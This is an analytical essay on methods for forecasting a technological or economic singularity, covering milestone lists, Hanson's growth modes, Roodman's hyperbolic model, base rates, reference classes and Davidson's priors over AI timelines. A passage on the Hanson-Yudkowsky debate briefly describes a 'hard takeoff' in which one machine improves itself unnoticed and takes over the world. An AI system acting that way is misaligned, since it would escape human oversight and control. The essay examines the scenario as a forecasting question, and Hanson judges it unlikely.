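A forecaster could cut a list off at an early date, fit the curve again and see whether the end date changes. Fitting the dates Modis published only through the entry for 1900, with the exponent kept at 1, gives a best end date of about 2030, almost the same as for the full list. It seems that a forecaster in 1900 could have made nearly the same prediction.

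An artificial list also passes this check. A compiler in 2000 could list dates from AD 400 to 1975, each half as long ago as the one before. Without the last two, the remaining dates are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years apart and still converge on 2000. Deleting recent entries doesn't remove the compiler's point of view, because that point of view also determined the spacing of the older ones.

Removing one event at a time is more informative. On the same terms, Modis's full list gives an end date of about 2027. Removing only the entry for DNA and the transistor moves the date to about 2070, while removing only the Internet moves it to about 2003. Removing an ancient event, such as the first orang-utan, hardly changes it. One person's opinion about which events since 1945 belong on the list can therefore move the forecast singularity by several decades.

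Lists from earlier centuries would be the best test, since their compilers had a different present. Korotayev mentions one early attempt to calculate a singularity date. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams did the calculation in two ways and got 1921 and 2025. Korotayev points out that the second date is close to his own result. But the first was only twelve years away when Adams wrote, as one would expect if forecasters tend to see history converging on their own time. Since the two dates support different conclusions, this single case can't settle the question.

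A researcher could ask historians in several countries to rate the importance of each event in a long chronology, without telling them why, and then check whether the top-rated events get closer together over time. If they did, this would rule out the explanation that the events were picked to suit a curve. The pattern could still reflect a bias towards recent events, because all the judges would be alive now.

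### Huebner's longer list

A much longer list led to almost the opposite conclusion. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, used a published chronology of science and technology that Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans had compiled for other purposes. He counted its 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages and divided the number per year by the world's population. By this measure, innovation peaked in 1873 and then declined. Huebner suggested that people either had already made about 85 per cent of the economically possible technological advances or were reaching the limits of the human brain.

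He accepted that the choice of events was subjective, but argued that such a list is still useful if its compilers apply the same standard throughout. He noticed that the compilers of this chronology may not have done so, since it has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. These entries exaggerate recent innovation, so he thought the true decline was probably steeper.

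The decline depends on dividing by population. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population had grown faster. Multiplying his fitted curve by population gives about 22 events a year in 1873 and 36 in 2000, a rise of about two-thirds. In Korotayev's formula, the pace of history rises more than fivefold between the same dates. So the long chronology also shows acceleration over that period, but far less than the short lists do.

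Kurzweil rejected Huebner's study, calling its data "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events" with no basis as a measure of innovation (Adler, *Entering a dark age of innovation*, 2005). Critics had said much the same of Kurzweil's own chart, and he had answered that fifteen lists gave the same line. Huebner's supporters can make a similar reply. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* describes a 2012 comparison in which a researcher named Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. If agreement between separate compilers is enough to establish acceleration, it should also count in favour of a decline in innovation per head. The two results are compatible, since Kurzweil's uses a few great events and Huebner's uses thousands of smaller ones, measured relative to population, but they suggest very different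 futures.

Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities such as the speed of transport and the cost of computation, and said that some had grown exponentially and some had not. This avoids lists of events, though somebody still has to choose the capabilities.

Huebner had also looked for a measure that didn't depend on anyone's judgement of importance, and used patents issued to US residents per head of the US population. This rate peaked in 1916, had halved by 1985 and was back to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999, according to Reason (2005). John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, found that it had reached 95 per cent in more recent figures, according to a passage from his review quoted in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a forum discussion started by stbalbach (2005). If that is right, the patent record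 looks more like a long dip than a bell curve nearing its end.

Modis took a position between Huebner and Kurzweil. His comment in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) is about the share of the world's people who produce innovations. That share can fall while the number of innovators rises. Modis agreed with Huebner that exponential growth could not last but, consistent with his logistic curve, expected a long, slow decline.

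Smart accepted Huebner's finding but argued that it concealed an acceleration, because more and more innovation happens inside machines, where people no longer notice it. Designing a modern car and organising its supply chain take an enormous amount of computation, none of which appears in a chronology. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, "then it is probably a minor event". That may be true of events a century old, but applying it to recent events means assuming that chroniclers can already tell which are minor, and the State Department cables suggest that even well-informed people often can't.

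## Forecasts from a few changes in the rate of economic growth

Forecasters can avoid ranking events by importance if they look only for changes in how fast the economy grows. Robin Hanson counts a change as a past singularity if the growth rate jumped and the jump was complete in less time than the old economy took to double. Only farming and industry clearly pass this test, so he has far fewer cases than a milestone list provides, but he can quantify both.

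### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output, from about two million BC to AD 2000. Because nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, DeLong (1998) had estimated it from population, assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per head. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with estimates from genetics, which suggest about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

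Hanson then treated world output as a sum of parts, each growing exponentially at its own rate. Suppose one part of an economy is worth 1,000 and doubles every 900 years, while another is worth 1 and doubles every 15 years. After a century, the fast part is still less than a tenth of the total. After about 152 years it becomes the larger part, and the whole economy then grows at nearly the fast part's rate. Hanson calls an era dominated by one part a "growth mode". His best fit needed four parts.

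| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson could not say what the 58-year mode was. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a simple sum, and leaving it out made the fit visibly worse. So he tried another formula, with an extra number to set how sharp each transition is. This formula needs only three modes, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, and industry becomes the larger part only in 2020. Both versions have eight adjustable numbers and nearly equal average errors, of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. The same data therefore contain either three transitions or two, depending on the formula that joins the eras, and Hanson preferred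 the version with two.

For IEEE Spectrum he rounded the doubling time under hunting to 250,000 years, so growth sped up by a factor of about 250 with farming, compared with 60 with industry. Both changes were quick enough to pass the second part of his test, but industry passed by a much smaller margin. The change to industry took a few centuries, against a limit of 900 years, while the change to farming took a few millennia, against a limit of 250,000 years.

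### How the count of doublings sets the date

To predict the next transition, Hanson assumed that eras contain similar numbers of doublings. In the article he counted nine under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which makes a transition "already overdue". But when he also counted the growth of animal brains as an era, with 16 doublings before humans appeared, he expected the transition around 2075.

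Whether to count brains is a question of labelling. Hanson included them because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until an animal had a large enough brain, though he acknowledged that bigger brains are not obviously growth in output. The figure of 16 doublings comes from fossils, which show that the largest brain on Earth doubled in size about every 34 million years over 550 million years.

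The other counts also depend on choices. Hunting has nine doublings because Hanson starts with 10,000 people two million years ago. If he started with his figure of half a million people in 750,000 BC, the population would double only three times to reach four million on the eve of farming. The count for industry depends on how one values new goods. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in output per head since then by a further four. Hanson's paper uses the series with this adjustment, which adds two doublings. If the article's count also includes the adjustment, removing it would leave industry with about eight doublings, fewer than hunting, and the next transition would no longer be clearly overdue.

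The date of 2075 does not follow from the doubling times in the article. Six more doublings at 15 years each take 90 years, so counting from 2008 gives 2098. The article also expects the new economy to double in a week to a month, but an economy growing 60 to 250 times as fast as today's would double in three weeks to three months. Both forecasts fit much better with the 6.3-year doubling time in his paper. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives 38 days and 9 days, and the paper's own comparison with brains gives 2072.

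In that model, growth is still speeding up, and output doubles about every 12.5 years by 2020. World output actually took 19 years to double after 2000, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). At that pace, six doublings from 2008 would take until about 2122.

Hanson's paper gives a much wider range of dates than the article does.

| Model and what it counts | If industry lasts as long as an earlier economic era | If it lasts as long as brain growth |
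|---|---|---|
| Four modes, doublings of world output | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Three modes, doublings of world output | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Three modes, doublings of the dominant part | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

The bottom row is easy to check. In the three-mode model, the farming part doubled about 7.6 times while it dominated. The same number of doublings at 6.3 years each, starting in 2020, ends in about 2067.

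Hanson had reached different dates before. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), dated 1 June, used a model of the supply and demand for investment and put a switch to fast growth "roughly another century and a half" away. Four days later, in a message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he wrote that the sequence of growth modes pointed to a transition within about 50 years. The two models make different assumptions about what drives growth, so he could consistently publish both. But the gap of a century between them fairly indicates how far the choice of model can move the date.

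Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. This is impressive, although DeLong's adjustment for new goods contributes to the growth. Hanson's preferred three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the takeover by industry around 2060 instead of 2020, but its estimate of the new doubling time was almost exactly right. Hanson concluded that such models are worse at predicting timing, which a singularity date depends on, than growth rates.

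Hanson called the implications "fantastic", but argued that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. By December 2000, he claimed only, in his paper's abstract, that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

### Two transitions as a sample

In his 2022 Metaculus contest essay, *Phase Transitions and AGI*, the forecaster Ege Erdil worked out what Hanson's two transitions imply, given that two is a small sample. The essay treats the number of doublings in an era as random. Its data are 8.9 doublings for hunting, 7.5 for farming, and at least ten so far for industry.

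Erdil's preferred model gives every era the same chance of ending at each doubling, and starts from a deliberately uninformative assumption about what that chance is. On this model, people have lived through 26.4 doublings and seen two eras end, and the chance that industry lasts at least x more doublings works out as

(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For x = 2, the probability of no transition is 86 per cent, which matches Erdil's figure of a 14 per cent chance of a transition within two doublings. The median is about 11 more doublings. Erdil gives about seven, using a simpler estimate of a 10 per cent chance per doubling. If output doubles about every 20 years, the median time to a transition is about 220 years with 11 doublings, or 140 years with seven.

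Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional, enormously long eras. With the same data, its median is about 175 more doublings, or 3,500 years. He rejected it as unrealistic because it gives a high chance of growth beyond any physical limit. He was probably right, but he had to rely on physics because two observations can hardly show which distribution is correct.

Uncertainty about the distant past affects the forecast date less than the forecast size of the next transition. Erdil mentions that the foraging era may have lasted only a tenth as long as Hanson assumed. If the population still grew from 10,000 to four million, the number of doublings stays the same and so does the forecast date. But the growth rate would have jumped about 25-fold at the start of farming instead of 250-fold, so one would expect a much smaller jump next time.

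Erdil thought people could see a transition coming only when it was less than half a doubling time away, which today means less than ten years. This fits how little Smith and Ricardo foresaw. He therefore did not count the ordinary growth rates of 2022 as evidence against a transition later in the century. But he said that to believe a transition was more likely than not within two doublings, a forecaster would need evidence about six times as probable if it were coming as if it were not. He thought the AI of early 2022 was much weaker evidence than that.

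Brian Holtz objected in the discussion that two transitions are not a series. He suspected that the word "phase" made people expect a simple law where there might be only three periods with little in common. Holtz said that Ray Kurzweil at least had dozens of points on each of his technology trends, whereas Erdil had two. Erdil replied that Kurzweil's trends are little help in predicting when the whole economy will change, and that anyone who expects present growth to continue is also relying on a model. He agreed that his essay alone did not justify calling the eras phases.

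The calculation allows for the small sample. Its central 90 per cent range runs from less than one further doubling to more than 90, or from about 14 to 1,800 years. But it doesn't account for Holtz's doubt about whether farming and industry are two cases of the same thing. If they aren't, the range has no clear meaning.

Erdil later gave a higher probability for different reasons. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which he wrote with Tamay Besiroglu, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. It defines explosive growth as about ten times the usual rate in today's leading economies. The formula above gives about a one in four chance of a transition by 2100. The rest of the case comes from arguments about machines replacing human labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that these also apply economic models outside the conditions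 in which they have been seen to work.

### A curve without labelled events

Roodman asked whether one curve could describe the whole record without any eras. His equation for growth is

growth rate = s × (world output)^B

where s is a constant. This has the same form as the equation for knowledge that Sandberg discusses, with B in place of φ − 1, so any B above zero takes output to infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to population in 1960.

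Wars, plagues and inventions keep economic growth from following a smooth curve, and one good century makes the next more productive. Roodman therefore added random shocks whose effects carry forward. When he ran the model twenty times from 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one run and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

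That range is narrow because it covers only chance events and uncertainty about the fitted numbers, and assumes the equation is right. Hanson had also fitted a hyperbola to his longer series, without random shocks, and it went to infinity in 2004. Roodman read his result as a sign that growth is unstable, and did not expect infinite output in any year. In a version of the model with exhaustible natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed.

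Roodman's model has no break built in, but its results give some evidence for one. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He did the same for later dates, each time using all the earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The last four data points, all since 1990, were unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results should be scattered at random, so three high ones in a row suggest that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The evidence is modest, since Roodman (2020), the technical paper, gives a probability of about 0.1 for a surprise as large as this surge.

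Roodman's model doesn't label events, but he still had to choose a starting date. He chose 10,000 BCE because older figures are especially conjectural, and because he thought human society took on its modern character only after language evolved. This excludes almost all of Hanson's hunting era. It also puts the transition to farming at the start of the series, where two data points 5,000 years apart can't show whether growth changed suddenly or slowly.

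### What the ancient figures can support

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined several sets of historical data, found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. His summary, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traces the population figures in an influential 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six of the main population datasets as "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures both Hanson and Roodman used, admitted that their treatment of early periods was hypothetical, but said they had not often simply made numbers up.

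The AI researcher Paul Christiano showed in his reply to Garfinkel that the population estimate for AD 1 can determine whether growth seems to have accelerated between farming and industry. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it about 13,000 times over the previous ten thousand years. It grew perhaps fiftyfold in that time, so growth must have sped up. But if the population in AD 1 was larger and only doubled by 1500, the same rate gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier period. That is close enough to the estimates that growth may not have accelerated.

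Garfinkel ran a test on population data up to 1700 and got a range of −0.2 to 0.5 for the exponent that Roodman calls B. The range includes both zero, which means exponential growth, and values that mean fairly strong acceleration. He gave the result little weight because the data were so poor.

Christiano accepted the criticism of the data but thought it applied to both sides. If the ancient figures are worthless, they can't show either separate eras or a hyperbola. A model with three exponentials has more numbers to adjust and should fit better for that reason alone. He suspected that people took it seriously only because they already thought of farming and industry as revolutions. The data since 1500 are better, and in them growth seems to rise continuously.

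Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration. Potatoes, maize and other crops from the Americas also raised population in that period, a boost that could happen only once. He leaned towards a distinct transition, partly because most prominent economic historians do. If a larger population was the main cause of faster invention, China, with roughly 30 times as many people as Britain, should have had a great advantage, yet most of the key inventions came from Britain. Before coal, almost all energy for work and heating came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how far output per person could rise.

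These are reasonable grounds for treating the rise of industry as a break, but most come from historians' accounts of Britain and China, and hardly any from the world output series. Analyses of that series alone have supported both a smooth hyperbola and separate eras. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used DeLong's figures without the fourfold adjustment and found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, as a hyperbola requires. Hanson used DeLong's adjusted figures and found separate eras.

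The dispute changes the forecast less than one might expect. Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but pointed out that Hanson's episodes still imply an explosive future. Garfinkel thought that someone fully convinced there had been two jumps should still give better than even odds to at least one more. Holden Karnofsky had used Roodman's projection in his own writing. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he agreed that his case for a dramatic acceleration this century would be somewhat weaker but largely intact if growth had come in a series of modes. Both models make another acceleration plausible, but there is little reason to trust either one's estimate of when it would come.

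### Finding a break by statistics

A change-point test looks for the date at which a series began to behave differently, without anyone naming an event first. For a series such as a country's output, the simplest version goes like this:

1. Plot output on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth is a straight line.
2. Fit one line to the whole period and add up the squared errors.
3. Pick a possible break date, fit separate lines before and after it, and add up the errors again.
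4. Repeat this for every possible date and keep the date with the smallest total.
5. Simulate many series that have no break, put each through the same search, and see how often the errors fall by as much.

The simulations in step 5 are necessary because two lines always fit at least as well as one, and the best of several hundred dates will look good by chance. A careful researcher also reports every date that fits nearly as well as the best one, and these dates may span decades.

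In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used wages and population together to estimate productivity growth in England from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are misleading for this period because the Black Death killed so many people that workers became scarce and wages rose, although productivity had not improved. If wages rise while population falls, productivity may be unchanged, but if wages rise while population holds steady or grows, productivity has probably improved. They found no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 2 per cent per decade from then until 1800, and about 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

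This gives two breaks. Growth began about 160 years before 1760, Toynbee's starting date for the Industrial Revolution, and sped up about 50 years after it. The result also fits Hanson's test poorly if one applies the test to productivity. The ratio is infinite for the rise from zero to 2 per cent and only 2.5 for the rise from 2 to 5 per cent. The sixtyfold jump is in total output, which was already growing slowly before industry because the population was growing.

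Earlier research had also made the break in British growth look more gradual. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated national output growth at about 3 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered this to about 2 per cent, mainly because earlier estimates gave too much weight to cotton, which was growing very fast but was still a small part of the economy. In their account, inventions transformed a few industries long before they had much effect on national growth. The Industrial Revolution still appears in the revised figures, but the change is spread over a longer period, so the date of the break depends more on which figures one tests.

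Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's work, made the same point about older inventions. Even a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming. A test on total output can therefore miss a technological break. The choice of series matters for recent history too. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years.

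The researcher must also decide how many breaks to allow. Each extra break improves the fit, so statisticians penalize each one. A larger penalty leaves fewer breaks. Hanson faced a similar problem with his 58-year mode.

Finally, a break is a departure from a pattern that the researcher has to specify. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that productivity grows by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 every year. After a century it is 300, and the growth rate has fallen from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A test that assumes exponential growth would show a slowdown, but under Philippon's model nothing has changed. If productivity instead grows by a steady 2 per cent, the yearly gain rises from 2 to 14 over the century, and a test that assumes constant gains would show one or more accelerations.

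A smooth hyperbola would also produce a false break in the five-step test, because two straight lines fit a curve much better than one. If one assumes hyperbolic growth between breaks, the transitions in world population over the last 12,000 years can fall between 500 BC and AD 500, between 1200 and 1400, and after 1950, with none at the Industrial Revolution.

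## Base rates and the choice of precedents

Some forecasts fit no curve and only count precedents. If events of some kind happened k times in the last T years, and are equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one more in the next H years is

1 − exp(−kH/T)

Here kH/T is the expected number of events, and exp(−kH/T) is the chance of none, where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. If a river flooded five times in the last century, the expected number of floods in the next 20 years is one. The chance of at least one flood in that time is 63 per cent, and the chance of none is 37 per cent.

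Forecasters call the frequency of past events a base rate, and the set of cases it is calculated from a reference class. Counting past events avoids arguments about where a curve ends, but the forecaster still has to decide which events to count and how to measure the time between them.

### Three base rates for the next century

The table applies the formula to the next hundred years in three ways. The percentages are illustrative, not published forecasts. The last row uses Hanson's count of doublings and assumes that the economy keeps doubling every 15 years, which gives 6.7 doublings in a century.

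| Precedents | Number | Period | Expected in the next century | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 2 | 10,000 years | 0.02 | 2% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 11,000 years | 0.22 | 20% |
| Farming and industry | 2 | 26 doublings of the economy | 0.51 | 40% |

The first and last rows count the same two events but measure time differently. In calendar time, a century under the pharaohs counts as much as the twentieth century. In doublings, a century of the farming era counts as about a ninth, and a century at today's pace as nearly seven. Which measure is better depends on what causes the breaks. If each one needs a certain amount of accumulated invention, doublings make sense. If farming began because the climate warmed after the last ice age, calendar time may be no worse.

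The two rows also cover different periods, because nine of the 26 doublings came before farming. If both counts start with farming, 17 doublings remain and the last figure rises to 54 per cent. If both start two million years ago, the last figure stays at 40 per cent but the first falls to 0.01 per cent. Either way, the choice of clock makes a bigger difference than the table shows.

The middle row counts general-purpose technologies rather than singularities. A general-purpose technology starts out crude, improves a great deal, and ends up with many uses throughout the economy. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, including writing, iron, printing, the railway and the Internet. The 20 per cent is therefore the chance of something on the scale of the railway. That is a much smaller event than a sixtyfold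 jump in the growth rate, so the figure should not be used as the chance of a singularity.

Their list also shows the problem with assuming a constant rate. Seven of the 24 technologies date from the twentieth century, and at that rate another one in the next hundred years would be practically certain. But like the milestone lists, this list may just cover recent times more fully.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the records don't determine which class to use. An insurer would quote a 40-year-old teacher who climbs mountains very different premiums as a teacher and as a mountaineer. The insurer can look for other teachers who climb, but each narrower class contains fewer people, and a class with one member gives no rate. Insurers usually have thousands of cases to divide up, while someone forecasting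 a singularity from farming and industry starts with two.

### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson has argued for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, about whether base rates can help forecast a singularity. They used two terms from the psychology of forecasting, the inside view and the outside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* defines the first as predicting from the details of a problem and the second as predicting from how similar situations turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to illustrate the difference with the story of a team he joined to write a school curriculum. The team expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

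In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought an outside view needed past cases almost like repeated rolls of the same die, and that there were none in history. He wrote that people who use looser analogies tend to pick them "after the analogizer has already decided what the results ought to be". Hanson replied that the article they were discussing had no such requirement.

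The argument resumed in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, it was mainly about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated in person in 2011. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson had described a version in which one machine makes a series of innovations unnoticed within a week and then takes over the world. He thought that was unlikely to happen soon. He argued that most innovation consists of small gains made by the many people who build and use things, so large systems tend to improve smoothly, and the world economy is the largest system.

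Hanson argued for the outside view because people who reason from the details of their own situation tend to be overconfident, and they usually carry on even after someone has warned them. He therefore preferred to start from past changes in growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans two million years ago, farming, and industry.

Yudkowsky answered in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that the choice of reference class can decide the result. A commenter called taw had classed belief in the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and claimed that none of these had ever come true, whereas Hanson's class contained four successes. Yudkowsky called such disputes "reference class tennis". People who agree on the class can still disagree about the forecast if they measure time differently. Measured in years, four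 events in 600 million years make the chance of another in the next century less than one in a million.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take. He thought it works when the forecaster has a dozen examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from each other. For larger changes he proposed a "weak inside view", which is also the title of an essay in his collected debate with Hanson. The forecaster looks at what has been causing events, notes the most extreme changes in those causes, and describes the likely consequences without attaching numbers. In his view, human brains had produced all past economic growth and had hardly changed in the process, so past growth rates would no longer be a guide if machines began redesigning the intelligence that does the inventing.

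Yudkowsky is right that two or four cases chosen by the forecaster are poor grounds for a precise probability. But a causal story about something unprecedented has no track record, and it is as easy to fit to a favoured conclusion as a reference class is. Hanson used both methods. He estimated the size and timing of the next jump from past jumps, but inferred its cause from the present economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, while farming, mining, energy and transport each account for a small share, so he concluded that only something able to replace or greatly improve human labour could speed up the whole economy that much. This inside-view argument doesn't depend on how many past events count as singularities.

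### Davidson's four reference classes

A forecaster who can't justify a single reference class can use several and see how much the results differ. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. To set aside how good AI systems were, he imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and who heard each year only how much effort people were putting in and that nobody had succeeded yet. His result was a starting point that forecasters would adjust for what they knew about AI.

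The counting formula is no use here because nobody had built AGI, so it gives a chance of zero. The usual remedy, devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years without AGI, this rule puts the chance for the next year at 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 at 20 per cent. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Davidson thought this absurd for such an ambitious project.

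So he replaced the 50 per cent with a lower first-year chance, 1 in N, and used reference classes to choose N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of AGI between the start of 2021 and the end of 2036 works out as

16 / (N + 79)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The table shows what Davidson inferred from each class and what that implies for 2036.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
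|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4%; 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 9%, or 4% | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
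| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least informative |

For the first class he listed eleven successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he lowered his cautious estimate to allow for them. He used the second class to check the method, which shouldn't predict many revolutions within a decade when applied to every technology under development. The conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI.

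The third class uses labelled precedents. Davidson assumed that two transformative events had happened, and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so this gave him an upper limit on the chance of AGI. He acknowledged that very few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's.

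Davidson picked these four classes because he could get somewhat meaningful limits from them, and did not claim that they were the most relevant. He combined them by judgement. He chose a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. In the simple model, this gives a chance of 1.5 to 9 per cent by 2036, with 4 per cent as the best guess. The estimates from the first class alone cover a wider range than that, so how one interprets a class can matter as much as which class one picks.

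Davidson's estimate also depended on how he measured the effort put into developing AGI. With his best guess for the first-year chance, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent if he measured effort in calendar years, 8 per cent in researchers' working years, and 15 per cent in computing power used. He also considered the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. With a first-year chance of 1/100, starting then cut the chance by 2036 from 8.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. He thought this misleading because ancient technology changed so slowly. When he weighted each year in proportion to technological progress, the chance rose to 5 per cent. After mixing different measures of effort and starting dates and allowing for the possibility that AGI can't be built, he arrived at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

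Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems, the time from a technology's conception to its realisation (as from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers), and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Davidson wasn't sure what first-year chances these would imply. As a rough illustration, if all six ambitions are 2,000 years old and only the moon flight succeeded, the rate is one success in 12,000 years of trying, which would put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 0.1 per cent. Giving ancient years less weight would raise the figure, but this class would still imply a probability far below Davidson's. Two reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, said that one should be readier to revise the first estimate if the classes give conflicting estimates.

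A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, objected that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and called the approach useless. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that the model doesn't require belief in literal trials because it amounts to a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take. He expected other reasonable distributions to change the result by less than a factor of two if they kept the same assumptions about difficulty. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it takes the assumptions about difficulty as given, and those came from the reference classes.

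### Counting jumps by a numerical rule

AI Impacts tried to make the labelling itself less a matter of taste, by looking for sudden jumps in measurable technologies and applying a numerical threshold to each. The rule, given in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, works like this:

1. Take a measure such as the height of the tallest building, and estimate its past trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential.
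2. When a new record appears, calculate how many years of progress at the old rate it represents, and subtract the years that actually passed.
3. Count the result as a discontinuity if it is more than ten years, and as a large one if it is at least a hundred.
4. Judge whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to be a clear break from it. If so, the discontinuity is "robust".

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, achieved in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years, just short of counting as large.

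AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends from 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity and 15 had a large one. The researchers found 88 discontinuities, caused by 63 events, but only ten of those events produced one that was both large and robust.

Few of those ten appear on anyone's list of turning points. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies them as the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. It also examined the printing press, the cotton gin and penicillin, and found no large, robust jump from any of them. Printing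 did make book production grow faster, cutting its doubling time from 104 years to 43, but the rule doesn't measure changes in growth rate.

The threshold doesn't specify which measure to use. The 1858 telegraph cable was a jump of about 2,000 years for a message of 140 characters, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but it isn't clear that they were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

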